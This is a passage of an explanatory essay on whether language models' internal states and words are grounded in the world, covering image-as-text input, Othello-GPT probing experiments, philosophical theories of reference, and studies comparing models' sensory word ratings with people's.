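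Developers have begun to do this deliberately, because a picture of a page can take up fewer vectors than its text. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, built a model that cuts a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and compresses them into 256 vectors, from which a language model writes out the text. They tested smaller settings on 100 English pages. The model got 98.5% of the text right from 100 vectors on pages of 600 to 700 text tokens, and 59% from 64 vectors on the four longest pages, which had up to 1,300 tokens. *When Text-as-Vision Meets Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) cites a finding that sending long texts as pictures can nearly halve the number of tokens a language model has to process.

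Although DeepSeek-OCR takes images as input, its accuracy depends heavily on the conventions of written text. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) garbled the wording of the pages so that the context no longer helped to predict what came next. The model's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%, while older systems that read text in several separate stages did much better. Much of the model's apparent reading had been guesswork based on patterns in language.

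Other models go further and use no vocabulary. *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learn by redrawing hidden patches in pictures of text. In one German example, the network redrew the "s" in "sein" as an "e", producing "eein". *One Image, No Tokens* (2026) gives a language model a whole sequence of Chinese characters as one image. None of these systems receives token numbers for words, but their input is still writing.

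The small-change test gives a different result for writing than for fur. Slightly darkening one pixel of the word "cat" doesn't change the word, but darkening enough pixels to close the gap in the "c" turns it into "oat". The letters are separate characters, as Goodman's first two conditions require, even though the network receives them as brightness values that vary by degrees.

Conversely, someone could type out the brightness of every pixel in a tiny picture of the cat, row by row, as ordinary numbers. A text model would receive only tokens, but those tokens would record a likeness, as the binary digits from the robot's camera did. The kind of input a model takes therefore doesn't determine what kind of content that input has.

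Text and an image of that text are not always interchangeable in practice. *Pixels for Programs?* (2026), which studies computer code sent as images, points out that a machine's ability to read such images does not make them equivalent to the original text. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a model that took raw image patches fell furthest behind one with a vision encoder on questions that involved reading text and charts. Conventional signs seem to be among the harder things to extract from patches.

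### Do images make a model more than symbolic?

The second speaker's conclusion is false in the broad sense of "symbol", because a photograph represents something. In the conventional sense, it is true at least for the photograph of the cat, because no convention made the picture look the way it does. This is so whether the model takes vectors or codes. The conclusion would not hold for a screenshot of a sentence, because convention determines what written words look like.

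Whether a photograph reaches a model as symbols in the formal sense depends on the model. A model such as Gemma 4 12B receives numbers that vary with the light, as ALVINN did, rather than arbitrary marks. Apertus 1.5 receives the photograph as marks as arbitrary as word tokens, which is how Searle assumed camera input would arrive when he answered the robot reply.

So the first speaker could use Searle's reply against Apertus, but she would be in the awkward position of holding that the codes prevent a model from understanding the cat's picture, while a model with patch vectors might understand it. The codes do throw away detail, and a model can't describe fur that its codebook has blurred, but a badly focused camera would cause a similar loss of information. The arbitrary numbering does less harm, because training can teach the network which codes behave alike, as it does with words. Xu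 and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5 is competitive with other fully open models at answering questions about images, though specialised vision models still do better at perception.

The second speaker also overlooks that a text-only model already computes with vectors after its first step. If numbers that vary by degrees were enough to make a model more than symbolic, GPT-2 would qualify without any pictures. The cat's photograph adds a physical connection to a particular cat, which might well matter for grounding. Experiments can test whether learning from pictures improves a model's grasp of words, but the word "symbol" doesn't help predict the result.

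### Does digitising turn the picture back into symbols?

The first speaker could also reply that the photograph stopped being a picture once the camera turned it into ones and zeros, so everything the model receives is still symbolic.

She is right at the level of the computer's memory. Binary digits fail the small-change test. The computer stores brightness level 127 as 01111111 and level 128 as 10000000, so a change too slight for most people to notice reverses all eight digits. Those digits are formal symbols, like the bits of GPT-2's machine code. But the network's arithmetic, like GPT-2's, depends on the quantities and not on how the computer encodes them.

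If she means instead that the camera has cut the scene into pieces and measured each one in steps, her argument also applies to eyes. Each light-sensitive cell in the retina responds to light from a small part of the scene. The optic nerve then carries signals to the brain as impulses, and a nerve cell either fires an impulse or does not. If dividing a scene and sending it in separate units made it symbolic, human sight would be symbolic too, and she would face the same difficulty as with the driver's brain.

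She could reply that nerve impulses are not arbitrary, because many cells fire faster by degrees as the light gets brighter. This is a good reply, but it works only against image codes, since a defender of the model can say the same about patch vectors, which also change by degrees with the light. She could add that engineers chose how a camera file represents brightness, whereas nobody chose how nerves do it. That difference is real, but it concerns where the code came from, and she would still need to explain why that affects understanding.

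Cochlear implants are hard to reconcile with the view that digitising an input prevents understanding. An implant's processor turns sound into digital numbers, performs calculations on them that engineers designed, and stimulates the hearing nerve with electrical pulses. Many people who use one can follow a conversation. A sceptic can reply that the understanding happens later, in a brain that works quite differently from a language model. That may be true, but it is an objection to what happens after the input arrives, not to digitising it.

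## A model trained only on the moves of a board game

A sceptic who accepts digital input still has to show that nothing like understanding happens inside the network. This is easier to study when researchers know exactly what the input describes, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing two-sided black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, each playing one colour. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs are then flipped to the player's colour. A disc can be flipped many times in a game, so the last few moves aren't enough to work out which moves are legal next.

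The model, Othello-GPT, had the same basic design as GPT-2 but a vocabulary of only 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The other four squares already hold discs when the game starts. The model was trained only to predict the next token in lists of moves from 20 million games, in which a program had picked each move at random from the legal ones. It received no board and no rules, and since token numbers are arbitrary, nothing in the input showed directly which squares were neighbours.

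After training, the model's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the model still almost never made an illegal move in games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, when the researchers had left all such games out of the training data.

### Finding the board inside the model

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used *probes*, small separate programs that learn to predict some fact from a network's internal vectors. They trained 64 of them, one per square, to predict from the vector at a given move whether the square was black, white or empty. These probes were neural networks with two layers, and the best set was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained copy of the model. That comparison is needed because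 a probe can learn to compute part of the answer itself, and even with the untrained copy's vectors, the probes got most squares right.

Simpler probes, which only multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results, did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why. The model did not record squares as black or white. It recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The two descriptions are related by

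c = m × s

where c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, m is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and s is +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A weighted sum can recover m from the vector, but it cannot multiply m by s. When Nanda and colleagues asked their simple probes for m, the probes worked well on 1,000 games that they had not learned from. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such probes succeed even on a version of the model with a single layer.

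A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about the board, but the model might make no use of it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the vectors in the middle of a game until the probes gave a different board, with one disc changed from white to black, for example. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model could not have been recalling a similar game. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with simple addition:

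x′ = x + αw

Here x is the model's vector, w is the direction the probe associates with a change in one square, and α sets the size of the change.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a story. Two people play Othello and call out their moves, and a crow at the window starts calling out moves too, nearly all of them legal. On the windowsill, the players find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches their board. If someone swapped a seed and the crow's next call changed to match, it would be hard to deny that the crow was using the seeds.

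Later work extends the result beyond one small model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It used tools developed for matching word vectors across languages to compare the models' internal features, and reports up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. A model can learn the game without pictures, but Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, found that a model given both the moves and pictures of the board predicted moves better than models given only one of the two. Its internal states were also more robust to irrelevant changes in the input.

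### Legal moves from an incoherent map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that a model can choose legal moves almost perfectly and still represent the game poorly. They propose two further tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, the model should allow at least one continuation after one sequence but not the other.

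Their best-known example is a model trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Nearly every turn it proposed was possible. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its directions included streets that do not exist, some of which ran over others. When they closed 1% of the streets and forced the model to find detours, its share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

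In their Othello results, the model trained on random games did well on the new tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Good players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, so championship games cover a much smaller part of the game.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello models to produce the whole board. The models often got squares wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Training to predict the next move had apparently favoured information that affects the next move over a complete record of the board. The earlier interventions still show that changing what a probe finds changes what the model does. But "the model has a board inside it" is too strong as a general description, and how much of the board a model contains must be measured separately for each model.

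### Why a rook is easier to learn about than a lemon

Even a perfect record of the board would be evidence about an unusual subject, because the pieces in a board game are defined by its rules. In chess, a rook is whatever starts in the corner, moves any distance along rows and columns, and captures what it lands on. Players who have lost a rook can use a bottle cap, and two people playing in their heads need no object at all. Someone who knows everything the rules let a rook do has nothing more to learn about what a rook is. By contrast, a person could learn every sentence ever written about lemons and still not have tasted one.

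A list of moves is also a complete record of a game, because anyone who knows the rules can use it to work out the exact position, whereas no collection of sentences about Paris describes the city completely. Othello-GPT had to work out the rules as well, but its training data contained everything about the games that its task required.

Even so, the moves of a game do not always settle what a model's internal states represent. In one simple game, two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, using each number once, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a grid, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, the winning sets are the rows, columns and diagonals, so the game has the same structure as noughts and crosses. If a model learned from lists of these moves, one observer could say that a certain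 internal state represents the number 5, and another could say that it represents the centre square. The moves would not favour either description. Someone who thinks that the game is only a pattern of play can say that the two observers do not really disagree, while someone who thinks that a square is more than its role in the rules can say that the model has missed something.

Much of mathematics resembles chess in this respect. The number 2 comes after 1 and before 3, and it is hard to say what else a person must know to think about 2. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines. The task is to give each point a colour from a fixed list, and each line has a rule that, for each colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. The conjecture says, roughly, that with a long enough list of colours it is NP-hard to tell networks in which nearly all the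 rules can hold at once from networks in which hardly any can. (If a problem is NP-hard, a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge range of others, which most researchers think impossible.) In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by one of its AI systems, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, described the release that month in "The Mathocalypse". According to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, the proof uses a completely new construction.

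The "colours" in this problem are just labels, so a system that has never seen a colour is at no disadvantage. If understanding means competent use, a new proof of a famous conjecture is very strong evidence that the system understands this part of mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the system experiences anything. Lean, which checks each step of a proof by formal rules, is very close to a pure symbol system in Harnad's sense, and few people would say that it feels anything when a proof is valid.

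The comparison with chess has limits even within mathematics. People use numbers to count lemons, which connects arithmetic to things outside it. The axioms of arithmetic, in their standard formal version, also hold for structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, so those axioms alone do not determine what "number" refers to. But human mathematicians face the same puzzle, so it gives a sceptic little reason to treat machines differently.

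### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière, who introduced the vector grounding problem, use the Othello results in a general theory of how a model's internal states could refer to things. They distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding, which link a representation to the thing it represents, to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to another speaker's interpretation, or to a store of facts. They think only the first, *referential grounding*, solves the problem, because the others connect representations to further representations without explaining how any of them came to be about the world. They make this objection to Harnad's own solution, which was to connect symbols to sensory representations.

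On their theory, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about the thing, because a chain of causes, possibly a long one, makes the two vary together.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

The first condition is easy to meet. Smoke carries information about fire, but it does not represent fire and cannot be mistaken about it. The second condition makes mistakes possible. Certain neurons at the back of the brain respond to edges in the visual scene, and evolution favoured them for doing so. If one fires when there is no edge, it fails to do what evolution selected it to do, and so it misrepresents the scene.

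A text-only model can meet the first condition through the people who wrote its training text. Most people know of enriched uranium only through what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in this kind of chain of communication.

The second condition is harder for a text-only model to meet, because its first stage of training rewards only predicting text. Their main answer is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In one common method, people rank several of the model's answers to the same question by standards that include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so this training favours internal states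 that carry information about the world. If the model then names Lyon as the capital of France, it has not only predicted an unlikely word but also failed at something its training selected it to do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about games. Predicting the next token in a list of Othello moves is hard without keeping track of the board, so training on prediction alone may select states because they carry information about the board. To the objection that such states refer only to more text, they reply that a game has a small world of its own, made up of pieces, positions and moves. No one placed a physical disc in Othello-GPT's 20 million random games, so this world has to be abstract, like the board when two people play in their heads. Vafa's later results also affect what the theory implies. If training selected a state only because it helped to predict the next move, the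 state may represent which moves are legal rather than the whole board.

### Why images and bodies may not help

The theory implies that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They are not necessary because fine-tuning can give a text-only model what reference requires. To show that they are not sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions. Its training rewarded it for pairing two pieces of data correctly, and they see no obvious way this could select the model's internal states for being right about the world.

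That verdict is hard to reconcile with what they say about games. If training a model to predict moves can select states that track the board, then training one to match photographs of cats with captions could select states that track cats, since tracking cats is a good way to do the task. They could answer that a game's rules supply a standard of correctness that captions lack, but many captions are also true or false.

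Their robot example is more convincing. In SayCan, a language model broke instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot carried out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so the robot's body made no difference to what the model's states were about. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with a simulated agent that learned the name of an unfamiliar object, a "dax", and received rewards for picking up the right object. In a 2026 post, they add that some newer robot systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and movements together. Training can then select internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

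On this account, what matters is which successes and failures shaped the model's internal states, so both speakers in the opening dialogue were wrong to focus on photographs.

### Doubts about the selection condition

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) accepts this kind of theory for the sake of argument but denies that current models meet the second condition. On its view, if a model has only learned to predict text, its states represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning shifts those states towards representing what people believe, because raters reward the answers they think are true. If every rater shared a false belief about uranium, fine-tuning would favour the false answer.

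This is a serious objection to the argument from human feedback. One reply is that children also learn from adults who reward answers the adults believe, and the children's thoughts are still about uranium. But children can later check some of what they were told. The objection has much less force in games and formal mathematics, where a program can check whether a move is legal or a proof is valid, whatever anyone believes. Reference may therefore be easiest to establish in these subjects, where it matters least because the rules fully define the objects.

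Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on the 2026 post, objects that the theory is too permissive. Engineers tune the simple controllers that regulate machinery until their internal states guide successful behaviour, so he sees no reason why those states wouldn't refer to things as well. ALVINN's hidden units would probably qualify too, since training shaped them to respond to features of the road. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they do not claim that a system with grounded states understands anything. They point out that the edge-detecting neurons don't understand edges either. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the right kind of grounding to study, but argues that their theory provides only another concept about grounding, rather than grounding itself. But any theory only describes its subject, and this one succeeds if it correctly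 describes which systems have grounded states.

### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the opposite side in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if someone produces them with the right kind of intention, and that language models have no such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that Sita's statement is false, although it would be true if "bat" had its sporting sense, so her intention seems to decide which sense the word had. They extend this to all words, because any string of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages, and something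 about the speaker has to determine which one is in use.

They do not require a conscious intention. They define an implicit belief as internal items that correspond to things and vary systematically with them, and an implicit intention as a connection from such items to behaviour. They give several reasons to think that models lack both. The word "bat" has the same vector whether it means an animal or a piece of equipment. Models are trained only on which tokens follow which. The same kind of network can also process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it indicates that its vectors encode language.

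The point about "bat" holds only for the embedding table, as with "bank" in GPT-2. The Othello experiments also give reason to doubt the second premise. Othello-GPT learned only which tokens follow which, yet it has internal items that correspond to the squares, vary with what is on them and help to produce its moves. These items come close to fitting the paper's own description of implicit beliefs and intentions.

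Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer this using the word "and". Some philosophers say that a word means "and" if people use it by two rules: from A and B together, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer either one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical switch can have the same pattern, with high voltage in place of truth. They argue that the pattern amounts to "and" only if A and B are already meaningful statements. A critic could similarly say that Othello-GPT's states fit the board but would also fit any other system with the same structure. This argument works better for "and" than for a rook, because "and" needs meaningful statements to join, while a rook needs only other pieces with roles of their own.

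They also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. They argue that a model trained on its texts would learn the same weights as one trained on English, so its outputs don't depend on meaning. That holds only if the two communities would write the same texts. What people write depends on their experiences and on what their words mean, so it is hard to see how the texts would match unless the things the two communities wrote about had the same pattern. This is easy to imagine for Othello, as the game of fifteen shows, but much harder for everything people write about.

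Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people can learn from outputs even if those outputs are meaningless. They compare an output to a trail in the sand that an ant happens to leave in the shape of a sentence. On their view, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote it, which gives it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning". People can often learn from chatbots this way because the natural interpretation of the output is often true. Even if they are right, a model's internal states could still be about something, because their conclusion concerns the words that a model produces. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory starts with the internal states.

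### Meaning as use

Others deny there is a grounding problem to solve. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that it arises only for people who think words get their meaning by matching things in the world, or that thought consists of symbols in an inner language. He prefers the view that a word's meaning comes from a community's norms for using it. Speakers treat some uses of "dog" as correct and others as mistakes, and these norms also settle what the word refers to. The norms leave patterns in text that a model can pick up.

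Gubelmann develops this view in response to a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus listens in on messages between two people on separate islands, learns their patterns and begins to answer in place of one of them. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail if the other islander, facing a bear, asked how to defend herself with sticks. Gubelmann replies that it might only need more text. If it had also listened to two experts who constantly discussed fighting off bears with sticks, it could give good advice without having touched a stick.

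The rook suits this view well, because what makes a piece a rook is the norms for what players may do with it. But following a norm seems to involve more than producing text that fits it. A chess player who makes an illegal move can recognise the mistake and take the move back, whereas Othello-GPT only produces a token. Gubelmann's argument would remove one reason for denying that models understand, but he leaves open whether they do.

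He argues against Coelho Mollo and Millière that a model's vectors need grounding only if there is good reason to treat them as symbols in an inner language. Philosophers posited such a language to explain how people can produce endless new sentences and draw systematic inferences, and he saw no solid evidence that language models could do the same. The Othello interventions suggest a different reason to ask what a vector is about. If researchers suppose that certain vectors represent the board, they can predict what happens when they change those vectors, whether or not the vectors form a language.

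### Placing the positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts published views by whether they credit models with a grasp of relations between words, reference to things, or both. He finds five standard positions and proposes a sixth.

| Position | Relations between words | Reference to things | Source of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | None |
| 2 | Yes | No | None |
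| 3 | Yes | Yes | The model's internal structure resembles the world's |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | The model belongs to a chain of people using the words |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots | Human feedback in training |
| 6 (Søgaard) | Yes | Yes | Both internal structure and the chain of users |

Søgaard suspects that people who hold position 1 would accept position 2 if pressed, because models plainly draw inferences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are an exception, since they deny that even "and" means anything when a model produces it. Gubelmann doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. He grants that models can pick up norms of use, as position 2 might suggest, but he rejects the idea that reference is a separate link that a model could lack.

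Søgaard assigns Coelho Mollo and Millière to position 5, though their suggestion about games goes beyond it, since Othello-GPT received no human feedback. He objects to their view because he thinks it has an absurd consequence. Suppose a language model already answers so well that fine-tuning changes none of its numbers. The model before fine-tuning and the chatbot after it are then identical, but according to position 5 only the chatbot refers to anything. As people copy both files, some copies refer to Paris and others do not, and nobody could tell which by examining the files.

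A defender could answer that history often makes this kind of difference. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even if nobody can tell it from a real one. But the forgery buys as much as the real note until someone traces where it came from, and the two models would give the same answers about Paris in every conversation. If reference depends on history in this way, whether a model's words refer need not explain anything the model does.

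## The word "red": learning from text alone and from text with images

The rules of chess completely define a rook, but no set of rules completely defines the colour red. A text-only model can learn from its training data that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, that red is closer to orange than to green, and that drivers stop at red lights, but it has no visual input. People who doubt that such a model knows what "red" means disagree about what it is missing, and so about whether photographs would supply it.

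### Direct and indirect grounding

Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* describes two ways to connect a word with the things it refers to. In *direct grounding*, the learner discovers by trial and error, with correction, which features distinguish one kind of thing from others, and so learns to do the right thing with it. For example, a child who finds green strawberries sour soon learns to pick the red ones. Harnad considers it trivial to then learn that other people call this colour "red". In *indirect grounding*, the learner gets the meaning from a definition whose words they have already grounded. Someone who has seen red and purple can learn "crimson" by reading that it is a deep red with a little purple in it.

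Definitions alone can't supply the meaning of every word, as the Chinese dictionary example showed. About 1,000 words would be enough to define all the others. Harnad calls these a *minimal grounding set* and says they are among the words children learn earliest.

Harnad thinks language models have neither kind of grounding, because they have not learned any category by dealing with its members, and definitions can ground new words only for a learner who already has some grounded words. He calls their success "cheating", because they match patterns across a vast amount of text whose writers had grounded their words. He adds that only the learner's words need grounding. A chatbot can therefore teach a sighted person what "crimson" means, as a printed dictionary can, so its usefulness as a teacher doesn't show that its own words are grounded.

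Harnad thinks grounding requires action as well as perception, so photographs would not satisfy him. His standard is a robot whose abilities with words and objects are indistinguishable from an ordinary person's. In *Language writ large* (2025), he adds that even passing this test would not explain what it feels like to understand a sentence.

### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) examines the argument that language models cannot think because they have no senses, and he denies that thought requires senses. His main example is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or form a mental image. It resembles the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who hangs in empty space, sees and touches nothing, and still knows that he exists. Chalmers argues that a pure thinker could judge that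 one plus one is two, prove that there are infinitely many primes, and wonder whether something outside it causes its thoughts.

Chalmers reasons that we can conceive of such a being, and that what we can conceive is possible unless something counts against it. The theory that every human concept, even "two", consists partly of sensory experience might count against it, but he takes the evidence to favour the weaker claim that some concepts do. As he admits, his argument is far from conclusive, because what people can imagine is an uncertain guide to how thinking works. But it does challenge anyone who says that a system without senses can't think at all to explain why arithmetic, for example, should need them.

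A language model also receives and produces text. Chalmers thinks a pure thinker with this ability could refer to Barack Obama or to water, because the people whose words it reads have causal links to both. The word "red" is harder, and he says that a text-only model, if it can think, is in the position of Mary, a character in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many people think she learns something when she first sees a tomato. Until then she can talk knowledgeably about red, but she only partly understands it.

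Whether photographs would change this depends on what counts as a sense. If any input channel counts, the text-only model already has a sense. If a sense requires conscious experience, photographs help only a model that has experiences. Chalmers also considers defining senses by whether their representations vary by degrees with what they represent, and notes that image files are digital. But digital brightness values still vary with the light, so patch vectors come closer to meeting this definition than image codes do.

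### What blind people know about colour

Mary is imaginary, but people blind from birth also learn colour words without seeing colours. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. They could hardly have learned this by handling red and yellow things, so language is a more likely source. The weaker effect suggests that seeing colours also contributes to the association.

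*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour to sort the same foods into groups. Someone can know that tomatoes and strawberries are both red without grouping them by colour.

On Harnad's account, a blind person can ground "red" through definitions, but a text-only model can't. She has held tomatoes, felt the heat of a fire and tripped over things, and has grounded far more than 1,000 words directly, whereas the model has no senses with which to ground any. Her case still shows that a word can have meaning for someone who has never experienced what it describes. A sceptic therefore can't argue that "red" means nothing to a model just because the model has never seen red. The sceptic has to argue from the model's lack of any senses,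 which applies to "heavy" as much as to "red".

### Text as a signal from the world

A model trained only on text may be less cut off from the world than it appears. Human senses respond to light, pressure waves and chemicals in the air, and *Text as a source of perceptual signal* (Yetman, 2025) proposes adding text to this list. Yetman argues that human writing carries enough information for a suitably receptive system to perceive the world through it, and that recent language models are receptive in the right way. Yetman does not claim that these models do perceive, but concludes that a system could ground its symbols without images or sound.

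There is some evidence that text carries a good deal of information about colour. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that models trained only on text arrange colours in nearly the same way as models also trained on images.

Still, the light from a tomato varies with its colour whether or not anyone is paying attention, whereas text records the colour only if a writer noticed it and thought it worth mentioning. Yetman could answer that light misleads people too, since a white wall looks red under a red lamp, and that millions of writers will correct one another's mistakes. But they will not supply what none of them mentions, and experiments are needed to find out how much is missing.

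### Comparing models' ratings with people's

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people rated 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing datasets. In one, 829 people had rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they were. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experienced what a word refers to through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body. The researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which had learned from text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, which had also learned from images.

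When asked about the senses, the models replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing. The answers show what the models have learned about human experience, but they don't establish whether the models experience anything.

For each feature, the researchers tested whether agreement between a model and a person was lower than agreement between two people. They found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensory features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of these results for the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

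A second analysis combined each word's ratings to compare words with one another. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but people's ratings as a whole put pasta closer to noodles. The researchers scored how well each model reproduced these distances between words, from 0 (no agreement with a person) to 1 (perfect agreement). The OpenAI models scored only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the other features, but about 0.21 lower for movement. The Google models scored about 0.23 lower for both the senses and movement.

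To estimate what images add, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. The image-trained models improved most on features closely tied to sight, such as how easily people can picture something. A feature's link to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI pair and 26% for the Google pair. This is consistent with images having helped, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, many of which OpenAI has not disclosed, and a stronger model may learn more from text about how things look.

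Results from newer models support that second explanation. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, one of which was colour. On the five sensory scales, the best models' correlations with people's ratings averaged almost 0.9. The Qwen 3 family allows a closer look, because it includes versions trained with and without images:

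| Model | Parameters | Trained on images? | Match on the senses | Match on movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | No | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3-VL | 4 billion | Yes | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | No | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 3-VL | 8 billion | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3-VL | 30 billion | Yes | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The larger text-only model matched people's sensory ratings far better than any of the image-trained ones. The table shows that a model can score well on the senses without images, which the 2023 results had seemed to rule out. It doesn't show that images do harm, because these versions differ in other ways too. But the second speaker in the opening dialogue was too quick to assume that images make the crucial difference. Chalmers similarly reports that versions of GPT-4 with and without images usually had nearly equal scores on standardised tests in words alone.

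Even some of the strongest models still do poorly on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, and larger models were not reliably better. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because people describe movements less often than sights, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

A good score on such tests may also have little to do with perception. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on 2,000 human ratings greatly improved its estimates of the age at which people learn words. If the same method worked for colour, a model could score higher without being trained on any images.

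The results were much worse when Chlapanis and colleagues did not tell the models what to rate. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four things that came to mind. They sorted the answers into types, including sensory details, emotions and word associations, and compared how often people and models gave each type for each noun. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.37 with people's, whereas two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. They used what they knew differently from most people, as did the blind participants who knew the colours of fruit but did not sort by them.

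Learning from images doesn't guarantee human-like associations either. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) tested multimodal models with experiments adapted from research on how people mentally simulate what they read. The models responded to some visual features, but their responses differed from people's when the experiments tested the orientation of objects or what someone could do with them.

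### Inside a model that links scenes to words

Ratings show little about how a model connects a word with a scene. To study that connection, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch. They began with transcripts of people talking to young children, which include notes on what was happening. They gave every word two token numbers, one for the notes and one for speech. Nothing in the input indicated that "book" in the notes was related to "book" in speech.

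In one test, the notes say that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". A model that has learned the connection should expect the spoken word "book" more strongly than if the notes had mentioned a toy. Wu and colleagues measured the difference as

G = average of log [ P(word | matching scene) / P(word | different scene) ]

where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct word. G is above zero if the matching scene helps. They tested 100 nouns, each in 10 contexts, and used the other 99 nouns for the different scenes. In networks of GPT-2's type, G kept rising during training. At first, it depended heavily on how often a word's two tokens had appeared near each other, but this explained less and less of it later on. The models had therefore learned more than which tokens tend to occur together.

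The researchers traced the connection to a few attention heads, the parallel attention operations within each layer. These heads carried information from the scene token to the position where the model predicted the spoken word. Switching off about seven of them in a 12-layer model roughly halved the typical probability of the correct word, while switching off as many randomly chosen heads made almost no difference.

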